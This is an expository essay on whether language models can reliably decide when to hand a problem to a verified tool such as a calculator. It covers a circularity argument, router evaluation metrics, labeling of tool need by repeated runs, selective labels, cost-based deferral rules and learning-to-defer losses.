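# Can a model reliably know when to hand a problem to a verified tool?

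## The decision and the argument that it is circular

A language model with access to outside programs can solve a problem by its own computation or pass it to a program built for that kind of problem. These programs, called tools, include calculators, solvers (which search for values that satisfy a set of constraints) and proof checkers (which confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules). A request to a tool is a tool call. The *routing decision* is the choice, for a single problem, between answering alone and handing the problem to a tool. Sometimes the model makes this decision, by writing a tool call or not, and sometimes separate software called a router makes it. A bad decision either leads to an error that the tool would have prevented or wastes time and money on an unnecessary call.

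### A model with a calculator

Multiplication is a convenient case because anyone can check the answers and make the numbers as long as they like. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for products, told it to reply with the integer only, and raised the size of the factors until it made a mistake. The model got every product of two numbers up to 126 right, but for 127 × 82 it answered 10314 instead of 10414. Sato calls the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes its zero-error horizon, which was 126 for GPT-5.2 on this task. That figure applies to one wording of the request. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a horizon of 15 with the same wording but made a mistake at size 13 with another.

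Small models fail earlier and more often. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplication problems. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. The wrong answers tend to be close to the true product. Those of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average, so a wrong product usually has a plausible size and, like 10314, doesn't look wrong.

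Large models also make more mistakes on longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that the accuracy of well-known commercial models on plain addition fell significantly below 100% as the numbers grew. The one exception was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually computed the sum with a short script. But the length at which models fail has changed over time. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check of products of up to nine digits by nine, found no model that could compute the longest product in May 2025. By an update of June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 got every product right on all five attempts.

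A model with a calculator still has to decide when to use it. Sato points out that the model may do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong. Calling the tool every time would remove the decision, but calls take time and cost money, and a solver can take far longer on a hard problem than a calculator takes to multiply two numbers.

### What "verified" covers

A *verified tool* is a program whose output is either proved or independently checked to be correct for the input it received. A proof about the program covers all inputs in advance. Checking is done one answer at a time, often using a certificate, which is extra output, such as a proof, that lets a simple program confirm the answer.

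Either way, the guarantee covers only whether the tool's output is correct for its input. Suppose a customer orders 82 items at 127 euros each, and the model sends the calculator 127 × 28. The calculator returns 3556, which is the correct product, but the customer's bill is wrong. Verification doesn't cover errors in translating a problem into the tool's input or in using the result. "The tool is always right" is therefore a weaker claim than "the final answer is always right", though the two are easy to confuse.

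### The argument

The case against reliable routing goes as follows. Call the answer that the model gives, or would give, without the tool its *unaided answer*.

1. To route well, a model must know whether its unaided answer is wrong.
2. To know whether that answer is wrong, it must have the right answer.
3. On the problems that matter, the right answer is what the model lacks and the tool supplies.

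It follows that the model can route well only once it has called the tool, and by then there is nothing left to decide.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since it only describes why anyone attached the tool. Premise 1 is too strong. A router can do well over many problems without being certain about any single one, as long as it hands off those where failure is likely. Weakening the premise this way is not enough to defend routing, because a defender of the argument can reply that someone who lacks the answer cannot know the likelihood of being wrong either. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premise 2.

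And premise 2 mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Knowing that 127 × 82 is 10414 is enough to show that 10314 is wrong, but you can also show this without multiplying 127 by 82. A whole number leaves the same remainder when divided by 9 as the sum of its digits does. The digits of 127 add up to 10, which leaves 1, and so do the digits of 82, so the product has to leave 1 × 1 = 1. The digits of 10314 add up to 9, which leaves 0, so that answer is wrong.

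10504 is also wrong, but it passes this test because its digits add up to 10. Another schoolroom test is that the product must end in 4, because 7 × 2 = 14, and the wrong answer 10314 passes that one. Tests like these catch some wrong answers, but passing them doesn't prove that an answer is right.

One can also estimate the risk of error before there is an answer to test. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, score each problem by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of nonzero digits. They find that accuracy falls steeply as the score rises, often to almost nothing above 100. Calculating the score does not require knowing the product, but the score gives only the odds of an error. Both 126 × 82 and 127 × 82 score 25, and GPT-5.2 got the first right and the second wrong. Balter and colleagues make the same point with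 47 × 36, which a model may get right while it fails on 89 × 67.

So the argument partly holds if "know" means being certain about every problem. Checking a product with a test that catches every wrong answer, for example, takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. But the argument fails if "know" means having good enough odds to act on. How good those odds are, and how much work it takes to get them, are empirical questions.

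### Solving, predicting and checking

Premise 2 looks plausible because it treats three abilities as one. *Solving* is producing the right answer. *Predicting failure* is estimating how likely the unaided answer is to be wrong, based on the problem and any other available information about the model. *Checking* is testing whether a proposed answer is right. A person or a machine can be good at one of these and bad at another.

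A model can predict that it will fail at a problem without being able to solve it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how far to trust itself. OpenAI adds that stating an appropriate level of confidence takes much less computation than being accurate. But total ignorance is easier to recognise than partial competence, such as that of a model that can multiply most three-digit numbers.

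Older evidence from people counts against premise 2 as a claim about minds in general. A person asked a question often has a quick sense of whether the answer will come. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) concluded that this early feeling depends on familiarity with the terms of the question rather than on partly recalling the answer, and that the processes behind it differ from those behind knowing the answer. This also suggests how such a signal can mislead, since a person may not know the answer to a question whose terms are familiar.

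In mathematics, people can often check an answer without solving the problem. Finding two factors of a very long number can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed pair only requires multiplying them. The gap between solving and checking varies by problem, and is wide for factoring but narrow for multiplication. The paper *Why language models hallucinate*, on which OpenAI's article draws, shows how to turn any language model into a classifier that sorts valid answers from errors. A model that reliably generates valid answers can therefore also be used to judge validity. This supports the true half of premise 2, that having the answer is enough, but gives no reason to think that a model must be able to generate valid answers to judge them.

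### The same argument about people

Psychology has a famous version of premise 2. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills that make someone competent are "often the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". For example, recognizing a grammatical mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it.

Kruger and Dunning's most direct test gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, each asking which cards one must turn over to test a rule. The weakest quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average but believed they had solved 5.5. Half the students then received a short training packet on this kind of reasoning while the others did an unrelated task, and everyone marked their own earlier answers right or wrong. In the weakest quarter, students with the training correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for those without it. Kruger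 and Dunning noted the paradox that the way to make people recognise their incompetence was to make them competent, which meant they were no longer incompetent.

Much of the wider pattern, in which the least skilled overestimate themselves most, may be a statistical artefact. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) and *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) argue that a low score is partly bad luck, and that near the bottom of the scale there is more room to guess too high than too low. The training result is harder to explain this way. But it shows only that competence is enough for self-assessment, which nobody disputes, and leaves open whether something less would be enough. Kruger and Dunning thought that it sometimes is. Basketball coaches can recognise good play that they cannot produce, and most people readily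 recognise that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs.

The study by McIntosh and colleagues supports part of the circularity argument. They had 151 people solve visual reasoning puzzles and rate their confidence after each one. Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they used the information they had no less efficiently and were less confident than the strong solvers. The researchers add that, without feedback on the task, people judging their own answers have no more information than they had when answering. The circularity argument is therefore defensible for a router that relies only on the model's own information. But a router can also use the length of the numbers, a remainder test, or a record of how the model did on similar problems with known answers.

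### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Evaluating a router requires first defining which problems it should send to the tool. A problem *needs the tool*, for a given model, if the model's unaided answer is not reliably right. Each routing decision then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the problem needs the tool and whether the router sends it. For example, suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 problems wrong on its own and, for simplicity, that its unaided answer to each problem is always the same. The router sends 90 of those 100 problems to the tool, along with 180 of the 900 that the model would have got right.

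| | Sent to the tool | Answered alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would be wrong | 90 (needed calls) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Model would be right | 180 (unneeded calls) | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

A *miss* is a problem that needed the tool but that the model answered without it. An *unneeded call* is a call to the tool on a problem the model would have answered correctly alone. The *miss rate* is the share of problems needing the tool that were misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The *unrouted error rate* is the share of problems answered without the tool that the model got wrong, here 10 out of 730, or 1.4%. If the tool is always right, and the model gives it the right input and uses the result properly, the overall error rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, compared with 10% without the tool.

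These percentages describe the same ten mistakes, and a developer who wants to impress will quote the smallest. The share of correct decisions would be a worse measure to quote. The router decided correctly on 90 + 720 = 810 problems, or 81%, but a router that never called the tool would score 90% and miss every problem that needed it.

Real counts show that two models with similar combined rates of wrong decisions can make different kinds of mistakes. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran small open models ten times on each of 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. They counted a problem as needing the tool if the model failed at least once, then made the calculator available and recorded whether each model used it. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made the wrong decision on 41.7% of problems and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct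 on 38.5%. Qwen3-8B didn't call the calculator on 140 of the 578 problems that required it, a miss rate of 24%, and most of its wrong decisions were unneeded calls. The Llama model missed 1,204 of 1,623, or 74%. The unrouted error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because a model that fails once in ten attempts will often be right on any given attempt.

Many routers start from a score, such as an estimated chance that the unaided answer is right, and two further measures apply to such scores. One is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a desirable but weak property. A model that assigned 90% to each of the 1,000 problems above would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 900 right, but its scores would not help in choosing which problems to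 send to the tool. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper of that name, similarly describes models fresh from their first stage of training as calibrated but unable to tell fact from fiction.

That model lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here a positive case is a problem that needs the tool. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the score is the router's yes or no, it ranks 90 × 720 = 64,800 pairs correctly and 10 × 180 = 1,800 incorrectly, and the other 23,400 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85.

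*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.89 and 0.96 for predictions of tool need made before the model has written anything. Its arithmetic problems range from 235 × 48 to calculations with numbers in the trillions, and a test with many such obvious differences in difficulty makes any ranking method look better. On problems of medium difficulty alone, the values are between 0.83 and 0.91.

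A router can also have a good AUROC and a high unrouted error rate. Suppose the same router gets a harder batch, in which the model would get 500 of the 1,000 problems wrong, and it sends 90% of those and 20% of the rest to the tool, as before. The AUROC is still 0.85 and the miss rate is still 10%. But the model now answers 450 problems alone and gets 50 of them wrong, so the unrouted error rate rises from 1.4% to 11% even though the router hasn't changed.

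## Establishing which problems need the tool

The example of 1,000 problems assumed that someone already knew which 100 the model would get wrong. In practice, a developer has to find this out and label the problems. A router learns from these labels and is tested against them, so labeling errors affect both training and testing.

### Labels relative to one model

One way to label a question is to ask a person or a strong language model whether it calls for a tool. This works when the answer is the same for every model. For example, every model needs a tool to find tomorrow's weather, and none needs one to paraphrase a paragraph. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark of tool-calling decisions, used the language model Mixtral 8x22B to sort questions this way and kept those that require live data, a database or a specialised program. It excluded calculation questions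 because it treats every direct answer as wrong, and models often do calculations correctly without a tool.

Whether 34 × 75 needs a calculator depends on which model is multiplying. Cheng and colleagues therefore label the problems separately for each model. They run the model ten times on each problem without the tool, at a temperature of 0.7, and label the problem as needing the tool if any run fails. A developer can change both the number of runs, N, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, 14.4% needed the tool for Qwen3-8B and 52.1% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two sets of labels must differ on at least 1,500 problems, so a developer who replaces the model has to label the problems again.

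Grading the runs requires the right answers. For arithmetic, the calculator supplies them. For some harder problems, a developer can start from the answer, for example by multiplying two primes to create a factoring problem. Developers need these answers only for practice problems, before deployment. The router then decides whether a new problem needs the tool using only what it learned from the practice problems, so it doesn't need the new problem's answer.

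### What the number of runs does

If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent run, it gets all N runs right with probability p^N. This is the chance that the problem receives the label "tool unneeded":

| Chance of being right on one run | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

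With one run, a problem that the model gets wrong one time in five will usually pass. Ten runs catch about nine in ten such problems, but they also flag four in ten of those that the model gets right 95% of the time. With one run, a problem has an even chance of passing if the model gets it right 50% of the time. With five runs, that accuracy rises to 87%, and with ten it rises to 93%. The choice of N therefore determines how accurate the model must be to count as "reliably right". In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the average share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing the tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9, with ten runs, increased it from 29.9% to 33.3%.

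The labels are least stable near the dividing line. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and a developer labels that problem twice, using ten runs each time, the two labels will disagree 48% of the time. No router can predict such a label correctly more than 60% of the time, so even an ideal router will get a mediocre score on a test with many borderline problems.

Ten correct runs on a problem are also weak evidence that a model solves it reliably. A model that fails on the problem 26% of the time has a 5% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 correct runs in a row.

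Sun and colleagues label a problem by whether the model succeeds when forced to answer without tools. A single run gives a noisy label for any one problem, but the share of failures across many problems is a fair estimate of the model's error rate. The all-ten rule, which counts a problem as safe only if the model solves it in all ten runs, overstates that rate. A developer can therefore use ten runs to decide which problems are safe and an eleventh to estimate how often the model gets those wrong.

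Running the model many more times would measure its accuracy on each problem directly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) averaged 1,024 runs per problem, enough to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within about 1.3 percentage points. But it counted a problem as within the model's ability if even one run succeeded. That definition suits a study of what a model can ever do, whereas a router that used it would withhold the tool on problems the model almost always gets wrong. Using 1,024 runs for each of 4,000 problems would also require 4.1 million answers, compared with 40,000 at ten runs each.

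### The unaided answer when a tool is present

These procedures take the tool away, but a deployed model usually has a tool available even when it doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They gave six models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, both with and without a related tool that could not answer them. One question asked for the indefinite integral of x², but the tool computed only definite integrals.

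The models answered 98.2% of questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer, but with a weather tool it replied that it could provide only weather information. The accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely changed.

The effect may be smaller for a multiplication problem and a calculator, since the calculator is relevant. But labels made without the tool in the prompt can still mark a problem as safe when the deployed model will fail it. A developer can avoid this by keeping the tool's description in the prompt during labeling, blocking calls to the tool, and using the temperature planned for deployment.

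### Need and benefit

A problem can need the tool without the tool helping. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions. *Necessity* is whether the model's score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. *Utility* is the score with the tool minus the score without it. *Affordability* is whether the gain is worth the cost of the call. If scores run from 0 to 1, utility can't exceed 1 minus the unaided score, so the tool can't improve the score on a problem the model already solves perfectly. If the budget allows only K calls, they are best used on the K problems with the largest gains.

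The researchers tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model worked without the tool, then with a required call, then with the choice of whether to call it. On products of two to seven numbers, requiring the calculator raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 42% to 100%. On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with small numbers replaced by large ones, requiring the calculator lowered the scores of all six open models and raised GPT-5.5's from 72% to 75%.

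Each calculator answer is either right or wrong, so the reported scores show how often the calculator helped and how often it did harm. The figures below are rounded percentages of problems.

| Model and task | Wrong alone, right with calculator | Wrong both ways | Right alone, wrong with calculator | Right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, products | 58 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5, word problems | 4 | 24 | 1 | 71 |
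| GPT-OSS-120B, word problems | 4 | 30 | 6 | 60 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, word problems | 5 | 43 | 29 | 23 |

GPT-OSS-120B got 34% of the word problems wrong on its own, and the calculator fixed only 4%. These problems also require reasoning and a correctly built expression, which a calculator can't provide. Wu and colleagues note that the experiment's limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words) per answer may understate the value of tools for models that reason at length.

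A router that perfectly identified which problems the model would get wrong on its own would lose no accuracy here by ignoring whether the calculator would help, because the calculator can do harm only where the model was already right. It would only waste calls on problems that come out wrong either way. Real routers also make unneeded calls, which can lower accuracy as well as take time. For the Mistral model, 29 of every 52 unneeded calls would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

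Web search can do the same kind of damage. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got a full score for factual accuracy. After a search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, the model wrote about football and scored 0.58.

Benefit is also harder to predict than need. Need depends on the model and the problem, while benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict both, and the ones for need were generally more reliable. The models had trouble with affordability too, and most went over budget even when the researchers told them the price of a call and how many calls they had left.

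Measuring how much a tool helps takes repeated runs, just as measuring whether a model needs it does. On descriptions of people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 alone and 0.86 when required to search. Picking the better result for each problem with hindsight would have scored 0.94. Part of that gain could be luck rather than good routing, because GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, where answers vary by chance, and hindsight gives the chooser two attempts at each problem. If a model were right 80% of the time on every problem, with or without a useless tool, choosing this way would score 96%.

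### When no call would help

Sometimes the model can't answer alone and no available tool would help. Suppose a customer asks for the total price of 82 items without giving the price per item. The model should ask for that price, since a calculator can't supply it.

*When2Call*, by Ross and colleagues, uses 3,652 questions to test whether models know when to call a tool. The researchers started with questions that a supplied tool could answer, where the model should call it. They then had Mixtral 8x22B write two variants of each. One lacks a required detail, so the model should ask a follow-up question. The other is on a related subject that the tool doesn't cover, so the model should admit it can't answer. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and did poorly. When given no tools, Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call 67% of the time. The best of three GPT-4 models chose the right kind of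 response in 64% of cases. The benchmark also contains some errors, since a manual check of a sample found 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers sound.

A yes-or-no label for tool need does not distinguish these cases. Because the unaided answer is wrong, the problem is labeled as needing the tool, and a router trained on that label will learn to make a useless call. Labels for a system that receives such requests therefore need a third category for asking or declining.

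### Labels that deployment doesn't produce

During testing, a developer can run every problem both with and without the tool, but in use each problem runs only one way. When the model answers alone, nobody sees what the tool would have returned, so a miss looks like any other answer. In the earlier example, the logs don't show which ten of the 730 unaided answers are misses.

The 270 problems sent to the tool are easier to label afterwards, because the tool's answer is on record and the model can try the problem again without it. But a developer who labelled only those would find 90 problems that needed the tool. Since all 90 were sent to it, the developer would calculate a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 10%.

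This is a case of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and links it to what medical researchers call verification bias. Doctors typically recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a blood test result exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking only positive results makes a test appear to catch a larger share of real cases than it does. Checking only the problems that a router sends to the tool likewise makes its miss rate look too low.

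The gap also affects retraining. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats routing between language models as a contextual bandit problem, where the learner gets feedback only on the action it takes. A router trained this way on its own logs gets no corrected examples of its misses, so it can keep making them.

Finding misses therefore requires running some problems both with and without the tool, including a random sample of those the model answered alone. Statistical corrections can't fully replace this. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*, a simulation study, applies to any good router, because a good router has few misses. With ten misses among 730 answers, a random tenth of the answers contains one miss on average, and about a third of such samples contain none.

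## Choosing a rule for handing over

A developer who knows how often a model gets a kind of problem right still has to decide what accuracy is high enough to skip the tool. A *deferral rule* sets this threshold based on the chances of a right answer with and without the tool, the harm an error would do, and the resources a call uses.

### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a call to the tool costs c, in the same unit, such as euros. Let p be the chance that the model's unaided answer is right, and q the chance that it gets the right answer when it uses the tool. The model can make mistakes in writing the tool's input or using its output, so q can be below 1 even if the tool never makes a mistake.

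Answering alone costs (1 − p) × L on average. Handing over costs c for the call, plus (1 − q) × L for the errors that remain. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

c + (1 − q) × L < (1 − p) × L,

which simplifies to

q − p > c/L.

With L = 100, c = 1 and q = 0.98, the model should hand over whenever p is below 0.97. The table gives this threshold for other values.

| Cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of a call | q = 1 | q = 0.98 | q = 0.80 |
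|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost. They study a classifier that can pass an input to a more expensive one, but their proof uses the same comparison for each input. They also cover the case of a fixed budget of calls instead of a price. Under mild assumptions, for every budget there is some price c at which the cost rule makes the best use of it.

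The rule also defines "reliably right" numerically. With ten-run labels, a problem the model gets right 93% of the time has an even chance of being labeled safe. To raise the 93% to 97%, the threshold in the example, a developer needs about 23 runs per problem.

Estimates of p don't have to be exact, because the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between p and the threshold, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show. In the example with a threshold of 0.97, suppose a router estimates p at 0.98 and lets the model answer alone. If p is actually 0.96, the average loss is 4, which is 1 more than if the model had handed the problem over. If p is actually 0.50, the average loss is 50, which is 47 more. An unneeded call adds at most 3 to the loss, even if the model was certain to be right.

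### A perfect tool

If the tool route always leads to a right answer, q is 1 and the rule is to hand over when the model's chance of error, 1 − p, exceeds c/L. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify this as Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked on in 1957 and 1970 for recognition systems that could decline to classify an input, such as a printed character, for a fixed penalty.

Chow's rule uses only the model's own error probability, p, and two costs. With a perfect tool, a model that has these values can apply the rule without knowing the tool's answer or how the tool finds it. Any remaining difficulty is in estimating p.

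The same is true if q is below 1 but equal for all problems. The threshold is then q − c/L, and the developer can measure q once by averaging over practice problems.

### When a threshold on confidence is enough

Many systems use a simpler rule and hand over when the model's confidence in its own answer falls below a fixed value. This is common in *cascades*, where an input goes through a series of models, each using more compute than the last, until one is confident enough to answer. The rule ignores q. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this does no harm as long as ranking problems by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q. The two orders match when q is constant, so a confidence threshold suits a calculator that receives only bare products.

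A confidence threshold works less well for the same calculator when the problems are mixed. Suppose a model has p = 0.6 on a long product, where the calculator route is always right, and p = 0.3 on a word problem, where that route is right only 28% of the time. The threshold hands over the word problem first, although calling the calculator slightly lowers the chance of a right answer. Wu and colleagues measured the 28% rate for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

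To test this, Jitkrittum and colleagues built what they call a specialist, a second model trained on every available dog image but only a few percent of the others. The first model classified all kinds of images. A threshold on the first model's confidence sent the specialist non-dog images, on which it was less accurate than the first model. Accuracy rose for the same number of calls when the system also considered the specialist's confidence, because it then handed over mostly dog images.

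They found two other situations in which confidence thresholds fail. In one, some training labels were random, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes, and sending those images to the larger model wasted calls. Similarly, if a customer's question leaves out the price per item, the model is rightly unsure, but a calculator can't help. In the other, the test images came from a different mix of classes than the training images. The larger model did better on classes that had been rare in training, but a confidence threshold didn't account for that.

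Checking the second model's confidence requires the call that the rule is supposed to avoid, so Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on a set of practice problems. They scored each problem 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise, then trained a small network to predict the score from the first model's output. The router can then decide without calling the second model. This method did better than confidence thresholds in all three situations, but the network could overfit its practice problems, even with only 64 and 16 units in its two hidden layers. When the second model's errors follow no predictable pattern, the method does no better than a confidence threshold.

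### Training the model and the rule together

These methods leave the model unchanged. *Learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, trains the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can concentrate on problems that the other party, called the expert, handles badly. The expert is usually a person, but it can be any fixed source of answers, including a tool.

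*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) studies classification, where the answer is one of a fixed list of labels. Each training example consists of an input, the right label and the expert's answer. A classifier picks a label, and a rejector decides whether to hand the input to the expert. The aim is to minimise the total of the classifier's errors on the inputs it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. The best possible classifier picks the most probable label. The best possible rejector hands over when that label's probability is no higher than the chance that the expert is right, which is the cost rule with free calls.

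Counting errors gives a training algorithm little to work with, since a small change to a network usually leaves every decision as it was. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. Their network has one output for each label and an extra output for handing over. A softmax function turns these outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. If s(y) is the share of the right label and s(defer) the share of handing over, the loss on one example is

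−log s(y) − e × log s(defer),

where e is 1 if the expert was right on that example and 0 if not. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the share of the right label grows. The second term shrinks as the share of handing over grows, but it counts only when the expert was right. On examples that the expert got wrong, training therefore pushes only towards the right label. On the others it pushes both ways, and the two compete because the shares have a fixed total.

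With enough data, the share of each label settles at its probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right, and the share of handing over settles at q/(1 + q). If the most probable label has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the shares are 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system hands over. Since both shares have the same denominator, the larger share always goes to the label or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right.

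The loss uses the expert's answer only to check whether that answer was correct. A system learning to defer to a calculator needs a record of which practice problems the calculator got right, but it never has to predict the calculator's answers.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which training the classifier and the rejector separately fails. The data come from two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between labels. A line works well for the smaller group but not for the larger one, which the expert classifies perfectly. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups, so its line probably suits neither. Adding a good rejector afterwards can't fix that line. If the two are trained together, the classifier can fit the smaller group and the rejector can send the larger one to the expert.

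They simulated a version of this 200 times, and joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points. But the gain appeared only after they changed the loss to drop the first term whenever the expert was right, so that the classifier was no longer trained to classify those examples. The original loss, for which they prove their main guarantee, did no better than separate training.

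The original loss did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The simulated expert identified five classes perfectly and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system got 70.1% right, compared with 62.3% for a system that trained one network to classify and another to predict the expert's errors. With the full training set, the advantage averaged about one point across experts that could identify different numbers of classes, so most of the benefit came from making better use of scarce data.

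In this experiment, the network trained with the loss that Madras and colleagues had proposed never learned to hand over. It eventually fitted its training images almost perfectly, so it seemed never to need the expert on them. A developer who estimates p on problems from the model's training data risks the same mistake.

The developer of a router can't retrain most language models, which rules out joint training for them. The product of two long numbers also isn't one of a short list of labels. The developer can still train a separate rule on the model's output, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did.

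### Probabilities that the cost rule can use

A system only has to determine whether p or q is larger when calls are free, but when they have a cost it must compare the difference with c/L, so it needs q as an actual probability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that Mozannar and Sontag's method often doesn't provide one. If the method assigns a share s to handing over, the implied value of q is s/(1 − s), which exceeds 1 when s exceeds one half. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and at chance on the rest, the implied value exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. The decision to hand over may still be right then, but the implied value can't be used in the cost rule.

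Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shares with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for handing over. The classifier for handing over learns only whether the expert is right, and its output always lies between 0 and 1. In the same test, the average gap between the estimated chance that the expert is right and how often the expert was right fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points, even though the researchers had capped the old method's impossible values at 1. The change didn't reduce the system's accuracy in that test or in tasks such as recognising hate speech and diagnosing skin lesions.

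### What "consistent" promises

Both losses are *consistent*. Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, minimising either loss yields the best possible classifier and rejector for the distribution the training data came from.

Real models can't represent every rule. In the two-group example, straight lines can solve the problem, but minimizing a consistent loss may still not find the right ones. A different guarantee, *realizable H-consistency*, covers this case. A loss has this property if minimizing it over H, the family of models in use, gives a system with no errors whenever H contains one. Mozannar and other researchers showed in 2023 that neither of the two losses has this property. They proposed one that does, but couldn't establish whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense.

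*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that a surrogate loss can be both realizable H-consistent and Bayes-consistent. It constructs a family of losses with both properties, including one that has them for any cost of handing over, such as a price per call. For common kinds of networks, it also bounds how far the system can be from the best in its family, given how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum. This bound applies even before training is complete.

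In practice the choice of loss has made little difference so far. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three datasets with three runs each. Accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predictions of reoffending, and from 96.3% to 96.8% on images. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

None of these guarantees ensures that the decision on a particular problem is right. Even the best rule may be a poor one, since it is only the best for the information the router receives. If a model gets 90% of problems right and nothing in the input indicates which, the best rule at a threshold of 0.97 is to hand over every problem. Consistency also does not establish how well a router does after training on a limited number of examples, which requires a finite-sample guarantee. Nor does it hold when the problems change, so a router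 trained on three-digit products has no guarantee on seven-digit ones.

### Learning from the router's own calls

A router could in principle adapt to such changes by learning while in use, but it would get feedback only on the problems it hands over, which is known as the selective labels problem.

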